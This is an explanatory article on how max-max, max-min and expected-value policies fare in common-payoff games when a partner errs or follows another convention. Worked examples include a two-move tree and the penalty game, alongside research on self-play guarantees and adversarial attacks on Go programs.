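# Max-max policies in common-payoff games: what happens when the partner does not maximise

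## Shared rewards and three ways to choose without knowing the partner

In a common-payoff game, also called a team game or identical-interest game, every player receives the same reward for each combination of actions. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase are in roughly this position, since they share the result whether or not the sofa arrives undamaged. No player has a motive to deceive another or to hold back effort. The players still have to coordinate, because each picks only its own action, and an action that works very well with one partner can fail badly with another.

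A player with a max-max policy chooses the action whose best possible joint outcome is highest, assuming the partner will do its part. If the partner does, no other policy earns more. If the partner slips, or pursues a different and equally good plan, the pair can end up with the worst outcome in the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy instead secures a minimum reward against any opponent, including one that makes mistakes. Much of the research on this contrast comes from computer science, where programs trained by playing with copies of themselves turned out to be strong opponents but sometimes poor teammates.

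### Players, policies and equilibria

A player is a human or program that makes choices in a game, such as White or Black in chess. An action is one choice open to a player, such as advancing the king's pawn. The reward is the number a player receives for the outcome, say 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in every situation, including situations that never come up, so a policy for Black contains a reply to every opening White could try. Policies can also involve chance, such as tossing a coin and going left on heads, and they are then compared by expected reward, which is the average reward over many plays.

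With those rewards, chess is a two-player zero-sum game. A much smaller example is matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin. One wins a point if the faces match, and the other wins it if they differ. Garrido-Merchán's monograph *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) pairs the vocabulary of game theory with that of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. It defines a common-payoff game as one whose reward functions satisfy u₁ = u₂ for every combination of actions, and a two-player zero-sum game as one where u₂ = −u₁. Most dealings between people fall between these two cases.

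A simple example of a common-payoff game is two people meeting in a narrow corridor, where each steps to their own left or their own right. If they make the same choice, they pass and both receive 1. Otherwise they bump into each other and both receive 0. A best response is the policy that earns a player the most against a given policy of the other player, so the best response to someone who always steps left is to step left. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no player gains by changing only their own policy. Garrido-Merchán suggests checking for one by holding everyone's policy fixed except one player's, asking whether that player could do better, and repeating this for each player. If no player could do better, the combination is an equilibrium.

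The corridor game has three equilibria: both players step left, both step right, or both toss a fair coin to choose a side. Players who toss coins pass each other only half the time, so they earn ½ on average. Neither can improve on that alone, because the other's coin makes left and right equally good. Reaching an equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee that a pair of players is doing well.

Always stepping left and always stepping right are equally good conventions, but each works only if both players follow it. Conventions can be much stranger. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) mention programs that had learnt Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players inform each other through restricted hints. The programs used the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable. This code works well between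 players who share it, but a human partner would not understand it at once.

Codes of that kind arise easily in self-play, where an agent (a player that acts by a policy, usually a program) trains by playing with copies of itself, as some chess programs do. In the corridor, an agent that has drifted towards stepping left trains with a copy that has drifted the same way, so it gets no chance to learn what happens with a partner who steps right.

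If one controller could choose both players' moves, a common-payoff game would be an ordinary one-person problem of finding the combination with the highest reward. Garrido-Merchán points out that this simplification preserves the best achievable value but discards the information about which of several best combinations each player will separately select. In the corridor, the controller correctly works out that the best value is 1, but two people without a controller still don't know which way to step.

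### A tree with two moves

In the corridor the players choose at the same moment, so they can fail even if neither makes a mistake. Carroll and colleagues isolate the effect of a mistake in an even simpler game. An AI agent moves left or right, then a human sees the move and replies left or right, and the game ends. The paper includes two trees of this game, one with a shared reward and one with opposed rewards.

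For the shared-reward tree, the paper's caption gives the rewards on the left branch as 8, the best possible outcome, if the human replies right, and 1, the worst, if the human replies left. For the zero-sum tree, it gives the agent's rewards on the right branch as 3 if the human replies left and 7 if the human replies right. The table below assumes that the right branch of the shared-reward tree also has rewards of 3 and 7, which fits the caption because both numbers lie between 1 and 8.

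| Agent's move | Human replies left | Human replies right | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Right | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Both players receive the number in the cell. The human's best reply is right whether the agent goes left (8 rather than 1) or right (7 rather than 3). If the human always replies right, the agent's best response is to go left, and each player receives 8. These two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

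A second, odder equilibrium is worth 7. In it, the agent goes right, and the human's policy is to reply right after right but left after left. The human loses nothing by planning a bad reply to left, because the agent never goes left. The agent can't gain by switching, since going left would bring 1 instead of 7. The example is artificial, but in practice too, a partner can look flawless until someone puts it in the one situation it handles badly.

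### Three rules for the first move

Both players receive the reward r(a, b) when the agent plays a and the human replies with b. The agent has to choose a before it knows b.

Max-max ranks each action by its best case:

`choose the a that maximises max_b r(a, b)`

Left has a best case of 8 and right a best case of 7, so the agent goes left and expects 8.

Carroll and colleagues built a planner that works this way for a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. At each step the planner computes the best joint plan for both cooks and carries out only its own first action. Then it observes what the partner did and plans again. Replanning helps it recover from a surprise, but every new plan assumes an ideal partner from that moment on. In one failure they describe, the best joint plan has the human put an onion in a pot while the agent fetches a dish and delivers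 the finished soup, but the human appears to be going for a dish to deliver the soup themselves. An agent that expects optimal play will expect the human to turn round, so it keeps heading for its own dish.

Max-min ranks each action by its worst case:

`choose the a that maximises min_b r(a, b)`

The worst case is 1 on the left and 3 on the right, so the agent goes right. The policy's guarantee, which is its lowest expected reward whatever the other player does, is therefore 3.

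The third rule is expected value, and it needs something the other two do without, namely a probability p(b | a) for each reply after each move:

`choose the a that maximises the sum over b of p(b | a) · r(a, b)`

Suppose the human errs by replying left with probability ε after either move. Going left is then worth 8(1 − ε) + 1ε = 8 − 7ε, and going right is worth 7(1 − ε) + 3ε = 7 − 4ε. The two are equal at ε = 1/3. If the human errs one time in ten, left is worth 7.3 and right 6.6, but if the human replies at random, left is worth 4.5 and right 5.

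Going left gains 1 over going right when the human replies well (8 against 7) and loses 2 when the human errs (1 against 3). The break-even error rate is the gain divided by the sum of gain and loss, 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. If the 1 in the table were −20, the loss would be 23, and left would be the wrong move at any error rate above 1/24, about 4 per cent. If it were 6, left would be better at every error rate, and all three rules would agree. The rules can disagree only when the action with the higher best case also has the lower worst case.

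The error rate can also differ between the two moves. If the human never errs after right, going left is better only if the error rate after left is below 1/7. Errors could well be more common after left, because ambitious joint plans are often harder for the partner to carry out than modest ones.

An agent may also know ε only roughly. Garrido-Merchán gives an example of choosing under this kind of uncertainty. One action gives a reward of 10 with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and otherwise 0. A second action gives 10 with probability exactly 0.7, so it is worth 7. The first action is worth more than the second at the midpoint of its range (7.5) but less at the bottom (6). The better choice in the tree also depends on which value of ε the agent uses. If the agent knows only that ε lies between 0.1 and 0.5, left is better at the midpoint of 0.3, by 5.9 to 5.8, but right is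 better at the pessimistic end of 0.5, by 5 to 4.5. More data on average behaviour would not settle whether to use the midpoint or the pessimistic end, because the two criteria are used to answer different questions.

### The same rules with nature in place of the partner

The first two rules are older than the study of learning agents. In decision theory, which deals with a single person choosing under uncertainty, they are called maximax and maximin. For example, a farmer must choose a crop before knowing the weather. Under maximax, the farmer plants the crop with the highest yield in its best weather, and under maximin, the crop with the highest yield in its worst weather. The formulas above still apply, with b standing for the state of nature instead of the partner's reply.

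Maximin began as a rule for play against an intelligent opponent, in John von Neumann's work, and the statistician Abraham Wald later extended it to games against nature. Several competing rules existed by the time Milnor (1951) studied them axiomatically in *Games Against Nature*, setting out general conditions and checking which rules satisfy them. In the same year, Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives the worst case a weight α and the best case a weight 1 − α. In the tree this makes left worth 8 − 7α and right worth 7 − 4α, which is the expected-value calculation again with α in place of ε. Setting the weight to 0 gives max-max, and setting it to 1 gives max-min. The arithmetic coincides because the human has only two replies and errs equally often after both moves. However, Hurwicz's α describes the chooser's temperament, whereas ε is how often the partner errs, which an experimenter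 can measure.

Decision theorists have mostly regarded maximax as wishful thinking, and it is when the outcome depends on something like the weather, which is unaffected by what a farmer plants. But the human in the tree sees the agent's move and wants the same reward, so their best reply is the one that produces 8. If the human knows the rewards and acts on them without error, going left is correct and requires no optimism. Max-max is therefore much better justified with a partner than against nature, but only if the partner is competent.

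Max-min has the opposite weakness. It suits games against an opponent who profits from the agent's losses, but a partner who shares the reward can cause the worst case only by hurting itself. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that when researchers apply adversarial training unchanged to cooperative games, agents have an incentive to sabotage their own side, which blocks the task and stops learning. The paper proposes requiring every agent to stay rational, meaning that its policy is a best response to at least one policy its partner might have. In the tree, this requirement excludes a human who replies left to everything. It still allows the human from the odd equilibrium, who replies left only after left, because that policy is a best response to an agent that always goes right, against which the bad reply never comes up. So even with a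 partner who is rational in this sense, the agent that goes left can end up with 1.

### What a wrong expectation costs

If the max-max agent in the tree is wrong about its partner, it gets 1 instead of the 8 it expected, a loss of 7. Its loss compared with going right depends on the kind of partner it has met. If the human always replies left, going right would have brought 3, so the agent loses 2. If the human slips only after left, going right would have brought 7, so the agent loses 6.

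A max-min agent can also be wrong. It goes right, assuming a payoff of 3, but a competent human responds by going right too, and they each receive 7. Because the agent was too cautious, they get 1 less than the 8 that was available.

In the zero-sum tree of Carroll and colleagues, the agent loses nothing by using the same caution against a perfect opponent. It expects the human to reply left whichever way it moves, so it moves right, where it expects 3, the most it can get against such an opponent. If the human errs and replies right, the agent gets 7, which is 4 more than it expected. The max-max agent with a shared reward already expects 8, the highest number in the tree, so if its forecast is wrong, it can only get less than it expected.

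## Why a max-max policy has no guaranteed minimum

In the tree game, a max-max agent goes left because the best reward there is 8, compared with 7 on the right. Going left can also lead to a reward of 1, but the agent would still go left if that reward were −1,000. In any common-payoff game where the partner has at least two replies, the max-max rule compares only the best entry in each row, so any other entry can be lowered by any amount without changing the choice.

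### The proof

Let a* be the action that the max-max rule picks, and let b* be the partner's reply that gives a* its best case. Suppose F is a floor, a reward below which no max-max agent can fall, and let b be any other reply. If r(a*, b) is already below F, then F is not a floor. Otherwise, we can make a new game by lowering r(a*, b) to F − 1. Since r(a*, b*) is unchanged, every action has the same best case as before, and the rule still picks a*. If the partner replies with b, both players now get F − 1. The argument works for every F, so no floor holds across all common-payoff games.

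Under the max-min rule, lowering r(a*, b) far enough makes the agent switch to another action, if one is available. The difference between the payoffs the two rules guarantee can therefore be arbitrarily large.

The max-max action always belongs to a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán proves this by noting that if one player could gain by switching alone, the switch would raise the reward of both players, so the original combination could not have been the best one. But the Nash condition does not limit what the agent loses if the partner moves away from b*. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy does limit that loss, because the opponent's equilibrium reply is already the most damaging one available.

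### The penalty game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied how programs learn to coordinate when they share a reward. One of their test games has a variable penalty k that is zero or negative. The agent picks a row and the partner picks a column at the same time, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Best case | Worst case |
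|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 0 | k | 10 | k |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 3 | k | 0 | 10 | 10 | k |

The game has three equilibria in which neither player randomises. The two in opposite corners of the table are worth 10, and the one in the centre is worth 2. A max-max agent picks row 1 or row 3 whether k is −1 or −1,000,000, because k is never the best entry in its row.

If k is negative and the agent must choose a single row, the max-min choice is row 2, where the worst outcome is 0. Randomising between rows can raise the guaranteed average payoff. An agent that tosses a coin between rows 1 and 3 receives (10 + k)/2 on average against column 1 or column 3, which is 3 when k is −4. With the same k, an agent that plays row 2 with probability 0.6 and each outer row with probability 0.2 expects 1.2 against every column. When k is below −10, the coin-toss average is negative,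 and any weight on the outer rows makes the guarantee negative. The max-min policy is then to play row 2 every time and secure 0.

A max-max agent cannot protect itself by choosing randomly between the two outer rows. If it plays row 1 with probability q and row 3 otherwise, its expected rewards against columns 1 and 3 add up to 10 + k, so the lower of the two is at most (10 + k)/2. With k at −100, the agent cannot guarantee an expected reward above −45 for any q.

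### What "arbitrarily bad" means

Without a central controller, each player may choose its action from a different best combination of actions. Garrido-Merchán writes that the result can be "arbitrarily bad" in games such as the penalty game.

The phrase "no guaranteed minimum" describes a family of games, one for each value of k. For any outcome, a max-max agent can reach a worse one in some game in the family. Within a single game, k is fixed, and nobody can do worse than the lowest entry in the table. Some tasks also have a natural lower limit. In the simplified Overcooked game of Carroll and colleagues, a pair receives 20 points for each soup it delivers and never loses points, so even two cooks who block each other for the whole game finish with 0.

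The size of k depends on the units of reward, and rescaling the rewards so that the worst outcome in each game is 0 and the best is 1 caps the possible loss at 1. But with k at −100, the old reward of 0 becomes about 0.91 and the old 2 becomes about 0.93. Row 2 now guarantees about 0.91, while the max-max agent can still end up with 0. It gives up that guarantee for a chance to gain at most about 0.09 more. As k falls further, the guaranteed amount approaches 1.

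### Measuring the exposure of one policy

A result about a whole family of games is of limited use to someone who has one trained agent and some idea of whom it will meet. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, define a measure for that situation, which they call vulnerability:

`vulnerability = reward with the training partner − lowest reward over a set S of new partners`

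In the tree game, an agent that goes left receives 8 when training with a competent partner. If S contains every possible policy for the human, the lowest reward is 1, so the agent's vulnerability is 8 − 1 = 7. For an agent that goes right, the vulnerability is 7 − 3 = 4. In the penalty game, the vulnerability is 10 − k for an outer row, compared with 2 for the middle row.

Whoever uses the measure has to choose S, and the choice can matter more than the policy does:

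| New partners in S | Going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible policy | 7 | 4 |
| Policies that may slip after left but never after right | 7 | 0 |
| Policies that slip at most one time in ten after either move | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Policies that never slip | 0 | 0 |

MacQueen and Wright suggest, for example, filling S with the policies that other self-play runs could produce, if those are the partners an agent will probably meet.

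Vulnerability measures how far an agent may fall short of the results its developers saw in training, so a policy with low vulnerability isn't necessarily a good one. In the third line of the table, going left has a higher vulnerability than going right (0.7 against 0.4), but its lowest expected reward is also higher (7.3 against 6.6). Going left is therefore the better choice with those partners.

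### The critical error rate

The break-even calculation for the tree game extends to any pair of actions. Suppose an ambitious action earns d more than a cautious one when the partner maximises the shared reward, and L less when the partner errs. At an error rate of ε, its expected advantage is (1 − ε)d − εL, which is positive when ε is below the critical rate d/(d + L). As L grows with d fixed, the critical rate tends to 0. A max-max agent ignores L, so it makes the same choice whether ε is above or below the critical rate.

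In the penalty game, suppose the players have agreed on row 1 and column 1, but the partner sometimes slips and plays column 3. Row 1 earns 10 when the partner keeps to the plan and k, which is negative, when the partner slips. Row 2 earns 0 in both cases. The critical slip rate, above which row 2 has the higher expected payoff, is therefore 10/(10 − k).

| Penalty k | Critical error rate | Clean rounds needed |
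|---|---|---|
| −10 | 50% | 5 |
| −30 | 25% | 11 |
| −100 | 9.1% | 32 |
| −1,000 | 1.0% | 302 |

The last column gives the number of consecutive rounds without a slip that an observer must see to be 95 per cent confident that the partner's error rate is below the critical rate. For instance, a partner who slips half the time has only about a 3 per cent chance of completing five rounds without a slip. With a penalty of 1,000, an observer needs roughly 300 clean rounds to meet that standard, and during those rounds the agent must either do something else or take the risk.

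The critical rate also depends on which error the partner makes. If the partner's errors land in column 2 instead of column 3, row 1 earns 0 and row 2 earns 2, so L is only 2 and the critical rate rises to 10/12, about 83 per cent. An overall error count that combines harmless and disastrous errors can therefore lead to the wrong choice of action.

A heavier penalty does not always favour caution. Garrido-Merchán analyses a smaller game in which two players each choose 0 or 1, receiving K if both choose 1, nothing if both choose 0, and −P if they differ. Choosing 1 is the max-max action, but choosing 0 is not safe either, because it brings −P whenever the partner chooses 1. Choosing 1 rather than 0 gains an agent K + P if the partner chooses 1 and loses it P if the partner chooses 0. The critical rate is therefore (K + P)/(K + 2P), or about 52 per cent when K is 10 and P is 100. It stays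 above one half however large P becomes, because d (here K + P) grows along with L (here P).

Payoff dominance favours the equilibrium with the highest reward, and risk dominance favours the equilibrium that is safer when a player is unsure of the partner. In the two-action game both criteria pick the same equilibrium, although Garrido-Merchán presents the game as a conflict between them. A player who thinks the partner equally likely to choose either action expects −45 from playing 1 and −50 from playing 0. A conflict requires an action whose outcomes are all mild, such as the middle row of the penalty game. With k at −100 and a partner who picks each column a third of the time, the expected payoff is −30 for an outer row and about 0.67 for the middle row.

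### Plans with many steps

Even if the partner rarely errs on any one decision, a long task can be likely to fail. Suppose a joint plan has n steps, the partner errs at each step with probability ε, independently of the other steps, and a single error spoils the plan. The plan then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 2 per cent error rate and 50 steps, this is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent.

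The error rate allowed at each step must therefore be lower. If the whole plan has the same stakes as the tree game, it may fail at most one time in three, which over 50 steps allows an error rate of about 0.8 per cent per step. With the stakes of the penalty game at k = −100, the limit is about 0.19 per cent per step. A partner who gets 99 steps out of 100 right is not reliable enough in either case.

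The calculation underestimates the chance of success for at least two reasons. Errors often cluster, for example because a partner is tired or has misunderstood the task. If a partner makes no errors in half of all attempts and errs at 4 per cent of steps in the other half, the average error rate is still 2 per cent, but the chance of success rises to about 56 per cent. Many errors can also be corrected. If the pair can correct three errors in four, the effective rate falls to 0.5 per cent and the chance of completing 50 steps rises to 78 per cent. Replanning gives Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked planner some of this ability.

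In other long tasks, a mistake in one round doesn't affect the next. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), agents play the penalty game 25 times in a row, with penalties as severe as −100, and their rewards add up. A mistake that triggers this penalty lowers the pair's score by 110 points, because they lose 100 instead of gaining 10. If the players aim for the same corner and the partner's mistakes trigger the penalty in 2 per cent of rounds, they average 7.8 points a round, or 195 out of a possible 250. If one mistake erased the entire score, they would keep it in only 60 per cent of attempts. Two tasks with the same length and error rate can therefore require different policies, depending on whether a mistake affects only the round in which it happens.

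### Errors, other conventions and other aims

So far the partner has wanted the right thing but failed to do it. The tree game isolates that case because the human has nothing to guess and there is only one solution.

Partners can make mistakes without being careless. In a problem that Garrido-Merchán works through, a victim is behind one of two doors, and each of two rescuers receives a private signal that is correct 80 per cent of the time. The rescuers each choose a door without consulting one another. They score 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one, and they incur a penalty if they split up. If both follow their signals, they split up 32 per cent of the time. This policy has an expected score of 5.36 when the penalty is 2, but −0.4 when it is 20. Once the penalty exceeds 18.75, the rescuers do better by ignoring their signals and always entering the same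 door, which has an expected score of 0. A severe enough penalty can therefore make accurate signals useless to rescuers who can't share them.

In the penalty game, two players can fail without any error at all. Both know the table, both want 10, and each can see two equally good ways of getting it. If each breaks the tie by tossing a coin, they meet in the same corner half the time and hit the penalty the other half, for an average of

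`(10 + k)/2`

When k is −100, the average is −45. The proof assumed only that a bad reply was possible, and here the bad reply comes from a partner following the same max-max rule. Claus and Boutilier encountered this problem with learning agents that scored each action by its best case.

More skill wouldn't help, since neither player has miscalculated. Garrido-Merchán notes that the players need a shared way of breaking ties, such as an agreed convention or a random number that both can see. "Take the first row and the first column" would work if both players number the options in the same order. Without such a rule, the two corners are interchangeable, and the centre is the only cell the players can single out in advance. If both aim for the centre, they get 2, which is better than the coin toss once k is below −6, so two capable players who have never met may have good reason to pass up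 the 10.

MacQueen and Wright reduce the problem to the corridor game, with the two actions labelled a and b. One player has learnt a in self-play and the other has learnt b. Each policy is optimal with its own training partner and belongs to an equilibrium, but together they earn nothing. Neither training record indicates this failure, because both show a perfect score of 1.

They also measured the effect in a three-player miniature of Hanabi. One of two hands is dealt at random, and only the first player sees it. That player sends one of two signals, and everyone receives 1 if both of the other players then choose the action that matches the hand. In 30 training runs, some groups settled on one meaning for the signals and some on the opposite meaning. When players from different runs met, the vulnerability was approximately 1, the whole available reward. Players who read the signal backwards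 are wrong every time, so they do worse than if the second and third players ignored the signal and always chose the same action, which would be right half the time.

A partner may also be maximising something other than the shared reward. A cook might dislike carrying dishes, or enjoy delivering the soup, and act on that as well as on the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans* models human biases as hidden reward functions and uses them to generate a varied set of training partners. With such a partner, the game is strictly speaking no longer a common-payoff game, although both players still receive the same official score.

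The tree game shows how such a partner differs from one who errs at random. Suppose the human gets a private bonus h for replying left. If the agent goes left, the human compares 1 + h with 8 and replies left only if h is above 7. If the agent goes right, the human compares 3 + h with 7 and replies left only if h is above 4. With a bonus of 8, the human always replies left, so the max-max agent gets 1 and the cautious agent gets 3. With a bonus of 5, the human gives up the bonus when the agent goes left, because taking it would lose 7 points of common payoff, but takes it when the agent goes right. The max-max agent then gets 8 and the cautious agent gets 3.

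So caution can backfire with a partner whose private aim is strong enough to override small stakes but not large ones. An estimate of the partner's average error rate would not reveal this, because the rate is 0 per cent after one move and 100 per cent after the other. But a stable private aim produces the same reply whenever the same situation recurs, so an agent that plays repeatedly with the same person can learn to predict that reply, unlike a random slip.

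## What worst-case guarantees secure in zero-sum and in shared-reward games

Suppose a chess player has two candidate moves. The first wins a pawn whatever the opponent replies. The second wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to one. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) uses a choice like this to motivate worst-case reasoning. Against a good opponent, the first move is clearly better, because the opponent profits from the one damaging reply and will look for it. With a partner who shared the reward, max-min would still choose the first move, even though the partner would not be looking for that reply.

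### The floor under an equilibrium policy

Write r(π, σ) for player 1's expected reward when player 1 follows policy π and the opponent follows policy σ. In a two-player zero-sum game the opponent receives −r(π, σ). The most that player 1 can guarantee is max_π min_σ r(π, σ), and the least to which the opponent can hold player 1 is min_σ max_π r(π, σ). John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two numbers are equal:

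`max_π min_σ r(π, σ) = min_σ max_π r(π, σ)`

This is the minimax theorem, and the common number v is the value of the game. In games with simultaneous moves, the theorem requires randomised policies. In matching pennies, a player who must choose one face can guarantee only −1, whereas a player who tosses a fair coin averages 0, the value of the game, against any opponent.

An equilibrium policy earns at least v against every opponent, and the argument takes a few lines. Let π* and σ* be an equilibrium. The opponent can't gain by leaving σ*, and any loss to the opponent is a gain to player 1, so

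`r(π*, σ) ≥ r(π*, σ*) for every σ`

Player 1 can't gain by switching from π* either, so no policy of player 1 earns more than r(π*, σ*) against σ*. Therefore no policy can guarantee more than r(π*, σ*), and π* guarantees exactly that, so r(π*, σ*) is the value v.

An opponent's mistake therefore either helps player 1 or changes nothing. In the zero-sum tree of Carroll and colleagues, such a mistake raised the agent's payoff from 3 to 7.

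Now run the first step again with a shared reward. The partner still can't gain by leaving σ*, but the partner's reward is now also player 1's reward, so the inequality points the other way:

`r(π*, σ) ≤ r(π*, σ*) for every σ`

The equilibrium reward is a floor in the zero-sum game and a ceiling in the common-payoff game.

The floor also means that agents trained separately for a two-player zero-sum game don't need to learn the same equilibrium. If player 1 takes its policy from one equilibrium and the opponent takes theirs from another, the pair is again an equilibrium with the same value. Schmid points out that this no longer holds outside two-player zero-sum games, as in the corridor.

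### Why self-play inherits the floor

An agent trained in self-play has met only copies of itself, but it can still have a guarantee against every opponent if its learning algorithm's average regret shrinks towards zero. Average regret is the extra reward per round that the learner would have earned by using the best single policy in every round, with the opponent's play unchanged. MacQueen and Wright analyse self-play by algorithms with this property.

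Suppose two copies of such a learner have played each other for many rounds and neither has regret above ε. Let u be player 1's average reward. Player 1's low regret means that no policy earns more than u + ε against player 2's average play, so v is at most u + ε. Player 2's low regret means that player 1's average policy earns at least u − ε against any opponent, and hence at least v − 2ε. With a regret of 0.01 in matching pennies, that policy loses at most 0.02 a round on average to any opponent, including opponents unlike any the agent trained with.

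The guarantee applies to the average policy, which picks a training round at random and plays as the learner played in that round. The policy from the last round may be much weaker. In matching pennies, a learner can swing between heads and tails indefinitely while its average policy approaches an even mix of the two, and an opponent who met it mid-swing could predict its next move.

The derivation uses the zero-sum property to turn player 2's low regret into a bound on player 1's losses. In the shared-reward corridor game, two copies of a policy that always steps left have no regret and earn the full reward of 1, but the policy's worst-case guarantee is 0.

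### Weak opponents and third players

A worst-case guarantee sets a minimum payoff but doesn't determine how much more the agent wins. If an opponent in matching pennies always shows heads, the player who wins on a match could earn 1 every round by also showing heads, but would earn only 0 on average by flipping a fair coin. Schmid notes that an equilibrium policy may not exploit any mistakes, even against a highly exploitable opponent.

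Exploiting a weak opponent exposes the agent to losses against a clever one. If the matching player shows heads with probability p, where p is above ½, it earns an average of 2p − 1 a round against an opponent who always shows heads and loses the same amount against one who always shows tails. At p = 0.6, the agent wins 0.2 a round from the weak opponent, but a clever one could win 0.2 a round from it. The same trade-off arises in poker. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an agent that uses the record of earlier hands to find and exploit an opponent's errors, and trains against a league of its own versions to keep its play close to equilibrium.

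The guarantee also generally fails with three or more players, even when their rewards always add up to zero. MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a small game, Offense-Defense. Player 0 can relax or defend. Players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or each other. Attacking a relaxed player 0 transfers an amount β to the attacker, but anyone who attacks player 0 loses β if the other attacker is attacking them.

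If player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other, everyone gets 0, and this is an equilibrium. If only one attacker switched to player 0, that attacker would win β from player 0 and lose β to the other attacker. But if both switch together, each gains β and player 0 loses 2β. The Nash condition covers only deviations by one player at a time, so it doesn't protect player 0 from a joint attack.

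Offense-Defense has a helpful structure, because each player's reward is a sum of rewards from separate two-player games, one with each of the others, and all the players' rewards add up to a constant. Games of this kind are constant-sum polymatrix games. Self-play with shrinking regret reaches a Nash equilibrium in them, which it need not do in other games with three players. Since the example shows that this isn't enough for a guarantee, MacQueen and Wright add a second condition, subgame stability: any equilibrium of the whole game must also be nearly an equilibrium in each pair's game, so that no player could gain more than γ there by switching. For a game with n players whose rewards differ by at most δ from those of a suitable polymatrix game, they prove that

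`vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ`

MacQueen and Wright tested the conditions on three-player Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards and two rounds of betting. They trained agents in self-play with the regret-minimising algorithm CFR+, using 30 training runs for each of 30 analyses. In the part of the game that these agents actually play, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which gives a bound of about 0.026. The bounds were on average 2.5 times the measured vulnerability, which was therefore close to 0.01. The new partners were agents from other CFR+ runs, so the figures don't cover an arbitrary pair of opponents who cooperate against the third player. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that something similar explains why self-play has done well in multiplayer Texas hold'em. In their toy version of Hanabi, δ and γ were both much higher.

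A two-player common-payoff game fails the test completely. In the corridor, the nearest constant-sum game gives each player ½ whatever they do, so δ is ½ and γ is 0. The bound on vulnerability is therefore 1, the whole reward, and the actual vulnerability is also 1. For any two-player common-payoff game, the same calculation gives the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, which can be read directly from the reward table.

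### What happens to the floor when training is approximate

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, and Go programs trained by self-play easily beat the best human players. A program that played an exact equilibrium, taking Black and White equally often, would average at least half the points against any opponent. Nobody can compute such a policy for a game with about 10¹⁷² positions. Researchers usually measure how far a program falls short of equilibrium play by its exploitability, the amount by which a best response to it beats the value of the game. They estimate a lower bound on exploitability by training an opponent to beat the program.

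Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's neural network to predict its replies but could make only legal moves. Its training used less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72 per cent.

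The attacker loses to amateur Go players. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group, which KataGo fails to predict. Human experts have learnt this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three ways to remove this specific weakness. In the first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, a small share of self-play games start from positions that exhibit the ring attack. For the second, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the fault lay in the type that KataGo uses. They then trained new attackers against each result.

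| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, and the attacker that beat it 81 per cent of the time won only 4 per cent once the program examined 4,096 positions per move. But that attacker had used less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but that none of the three defences withstands an attacker that adapts. They suspect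 that self-play itself is to blame, because a program has little incentive to explore unusual positions against an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way.

Trained agents in other competitive games can also be exploited, with one exception. *VGC-Bench* (2025) trained attackers against the strongest Pokémon agent in each of four settings, and after three million training steps each attacker won about 100 per cent of its games. An agent from the same project had won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that people could beat trained Street Fighter agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moments. The exception is Liar's Poker, where *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that attackers earned about 1 point per round against an early version of its agent but had increasing trouble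 as the agent's self-play continued.

High exploitability doesn't make KataGo a weak player. Schmid observes that a chess program with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, although the first plays much better. The Go attackers had to search for KataGo's weakness, with access to its network and a great deal of computing power, and an ordinary player who makes mistakes will still lose to it. In the corridor, by contrast, a new partner exposes the agent's weakness just by stepping to the other side. So in ordinary play, even the imperfect guarantee of a trained zero-sum agent is worth more than anything self-play secures with a partner.

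### The partner as saboteur

An engineer who wants to guarantee a minimum reward in a common-payoff game could use max-min, as in a zero-sum game. The worst-case partner is then a saboteur who gives up their own reward to reduce the agent's.

One of the kitchens in Carroll and colleagues' cooking experiments is Forced Coordination, where neither player can serve a dish alone. A partner who stands still keeps the score at its minimum, so every policy has a guarantee of 0. Under max-min, an excellent cook therefore ranks no higher than one who walks around aimlessly, and a program trained on this criterion alone would have nothing to learn from.

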